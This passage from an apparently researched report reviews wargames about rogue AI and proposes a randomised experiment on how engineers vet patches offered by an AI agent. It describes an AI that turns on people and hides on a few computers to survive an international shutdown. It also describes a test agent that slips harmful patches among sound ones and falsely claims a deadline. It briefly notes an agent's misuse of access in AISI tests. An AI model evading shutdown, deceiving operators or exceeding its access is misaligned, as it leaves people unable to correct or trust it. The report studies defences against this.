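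A third game, held in Washington, seems to support the argument that refusing all help from AI can do harm. After the AI turned openly against people, the players, who included former officials and prominent AI thinkers, agreed to shut AI down internationally and unplugged all the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most players thought it would probably outwit everyone and regain power. One thought it hadn't helped that they had also switched off every AI that might have competed with it.

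It is unclear whether refusing help was the mistake. The AI escaped while the shutdown was still under way, so the players might have done better by acting faster, with or without help from other AIs. They also decided they had lost after discussing what would probably happen, without playing it out. If they had kept the other AIs running, they would have needed a way to tell which ones were safe. The game did show that much depends on whether a shutdown is possible. The Washington players managed a worldwide shutdown, but all four of RAND's groups questioned whether the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale even at home.

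*Intelligence Rising* is another game about the future of AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years and found that races to develop AI were destabilising and that corporate and national interests were hard to align. Rivals in such a race might not believe each other's warnings that an AI's help is harmful.

### Why the exercises reveal little about vetting

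Each group reaches its decisions together, so it counts as roughly one observation, and even 43 games or 52 runs provide less evidence than they may seem to. Robot Insurgency had four groups. If all four did something, one can be 95% confident only that at least 47% of similar groups would do the same. The researchers also made small changes to the scenario and options between runs, which sharpened the discussion but made the runs harder to compare.

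The organisers choose the players too. For Robot Insurgency, RAND looked first for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people recommended by other guests and its own experts. These players are well suited to discussing national strategy. But in a hospital outage, night-shift engineers would decide whether to install a patch, and they might be less suspicious of AI or better at reading code.

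The most serious limitation is that checking is too easy in a discussion. A player can say "have our experts examine it", and the facilitator decides what the experts find. The player doesn't have to read 300 lines of code, wait while patients go without treatment or notice the one line that matters. So even if every player in every exercise had promised to vet the AI's help, that would show only that they knew they should.

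None of the rogue AI exercises described here had a comparison group of similar players who faced the same crisis without a deadline or with a rule agreed beforehand. Their records may also be incomplete. For the games on economic disruption, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then reviewed the findings for accuracy and completeness. Reviewers can easily miss an omission if they read the summary without going back to the notes.

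Exercises are still useful for finding questions nobody had thought to ask. They revealed that a government might depend on a developer it had funded, which experiments on hurried pathologists would not have shown. Girven describes RAND's aim as preparation rather than prediction.

In the Carnegie Endowment's (2024) exercise about a blockade of Taiwan, the experts immediately wanted to question the imaginary AI assistant, and the organisers concluded that AI could slow decisions down. This hints that careful people may respond to an AI's advice by taking longer to decide. But the experts were discussing an assistant on their own side, and they never had to act on its advice.

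No published exercise appears to have measured vetting directly, by counting how many of an AI's offers players checked or how many harmful ones they accepted.

### How to measure vetting in an experiment

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran two crisis games as a randomised trial. *Algorithmic Stability* reports that 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, played a country in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers randomly assigned them to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same information, except that only one knew how far the rival relied on AI. The rival followed a script, so both groups faced the same moves. Players chose their responses from a list of 24, which made the choices easy to count.

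The groups' choices in the opening round did not differ significantly, but a trial this small can easily miss a real effect. With 14 or 15 players in each group, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 25% against 75%, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. In the alien-medicine puzzles, the share of faulty advice that people followed rose by only 18 percentage points when a timer appeared. The CSIS players also discussed the crisis with others in their room, so their choices influenced each other and provide less evidence than 29 independent decisions would.

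An experiment on vetting could keep the random assignment and the script but use working engineers and real code. Teams of four would spend a day running a simulated hospital network with no internet connection. An AI agent would offer every team the same 20 short patches, four of them secretly harmful. The harm could be symbolic, such as a file that records when a real attack would have stolen a password.

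The agent would tell half the teams, chosen at random, that each fault was about to reach the backups. The rest would receive the same patches without a deadline. The faults would do the same damage per minute for every team, so any difference between the two halves would come from the agent's false claim.

A second random draw would decide how each team accepts help from the agent. Half the teams would use their own judgment. The other half would follow a rule, received the week before, that lists the checks, requires approval from someone outside the room and forbids installing a patch until the checks are finished. Extra teams could work without the agent, to show how long the repairs take when people refuse all its help.

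The computers would record which files people opened and which tests they ran, so the organisers would not have to rely on what people said they had checked. Several results would correspond to quantities in the earlier calculation.

| What the organisers count | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Offers that teams check before installing | Whether people vet without a rule that makes them |
| Harmful patches that teams install | How much review misses (1 − s) |
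| Sound patches that teams reject | How much good help caution loses (f) |
| Time from offer to decision | How long review takes (t) |
| Occasions when teams break the rule | Whether it survives pressure |

The organisers need to report harmful acceptances and mistaken rejections together, because a team that installs nothing will accept no harmful patches but will leave the hospitals on paper charts all day. They could give one point for each sound patch installed and take away ten for each harmful one, the same ratio as in the earlier calculation.

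The experiment would need many teams. Suppose a deadline raises the share of harmful patches that teams install from 41% to 59%, the same increase as in the puzzles. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the organisers would need 120 independent decisions with a deadline and 120 without. Each team makes four decisions about harmful patches, but these are not independent, because a team that is careless about one will tend to be careless about the others. If the correlation between a team's decisions is 0.3, the experiment needs about 114 teams, or 456 engineers. Testing 114 teams would take more than twice as many sessions as RAND had run by October 2025.

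The same 114 teams could test both the rule and the deadline, because each team belongs to one group in each comparison. If the rule has a large effect, such as cutting the share of harmful patches that teams install from 50% to 20%, 38 teams would be enough to detect it. Testing whether the rule helps more under a deadline would take far more teams than either comparison alone.

A real AI could play the agent, which would let teams question it about its patches. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a June 2026 wargame in which an AI played a hostile state. The AI sometimes behaved too rationally and underplayed leaders' psychology and political volatility. This matters less when the character is itself an AI, but a live model would tell different teams different things, which would make the teams harder to compare. The organisers could prepare the same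 patches and first messages for every team in advance, then let the model answer questions. They should still keep it off the internet, given what the Mythos 5 agent did with its access in the AISI tests.

Engineers who know they are in an experiment about a rogue AI will probably check more than they would at work. The organisers could call the exercise an outage rehearsal and explain its full purpose afterwards. They could also mix in patches from human suppliers so that the agent's offers don't stand out.

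Even so, once a team had found two harmful patches, it would start looking for more, whereas a real hospital might see one in several years. Lijo's AI reviewers checked far less when they believed mistakes were rare, and people may do the same. The organisers could make the experiment more realistic by giving each team only one harmful patch, but they would then need 240 teams to detect the same effect of a deadline.
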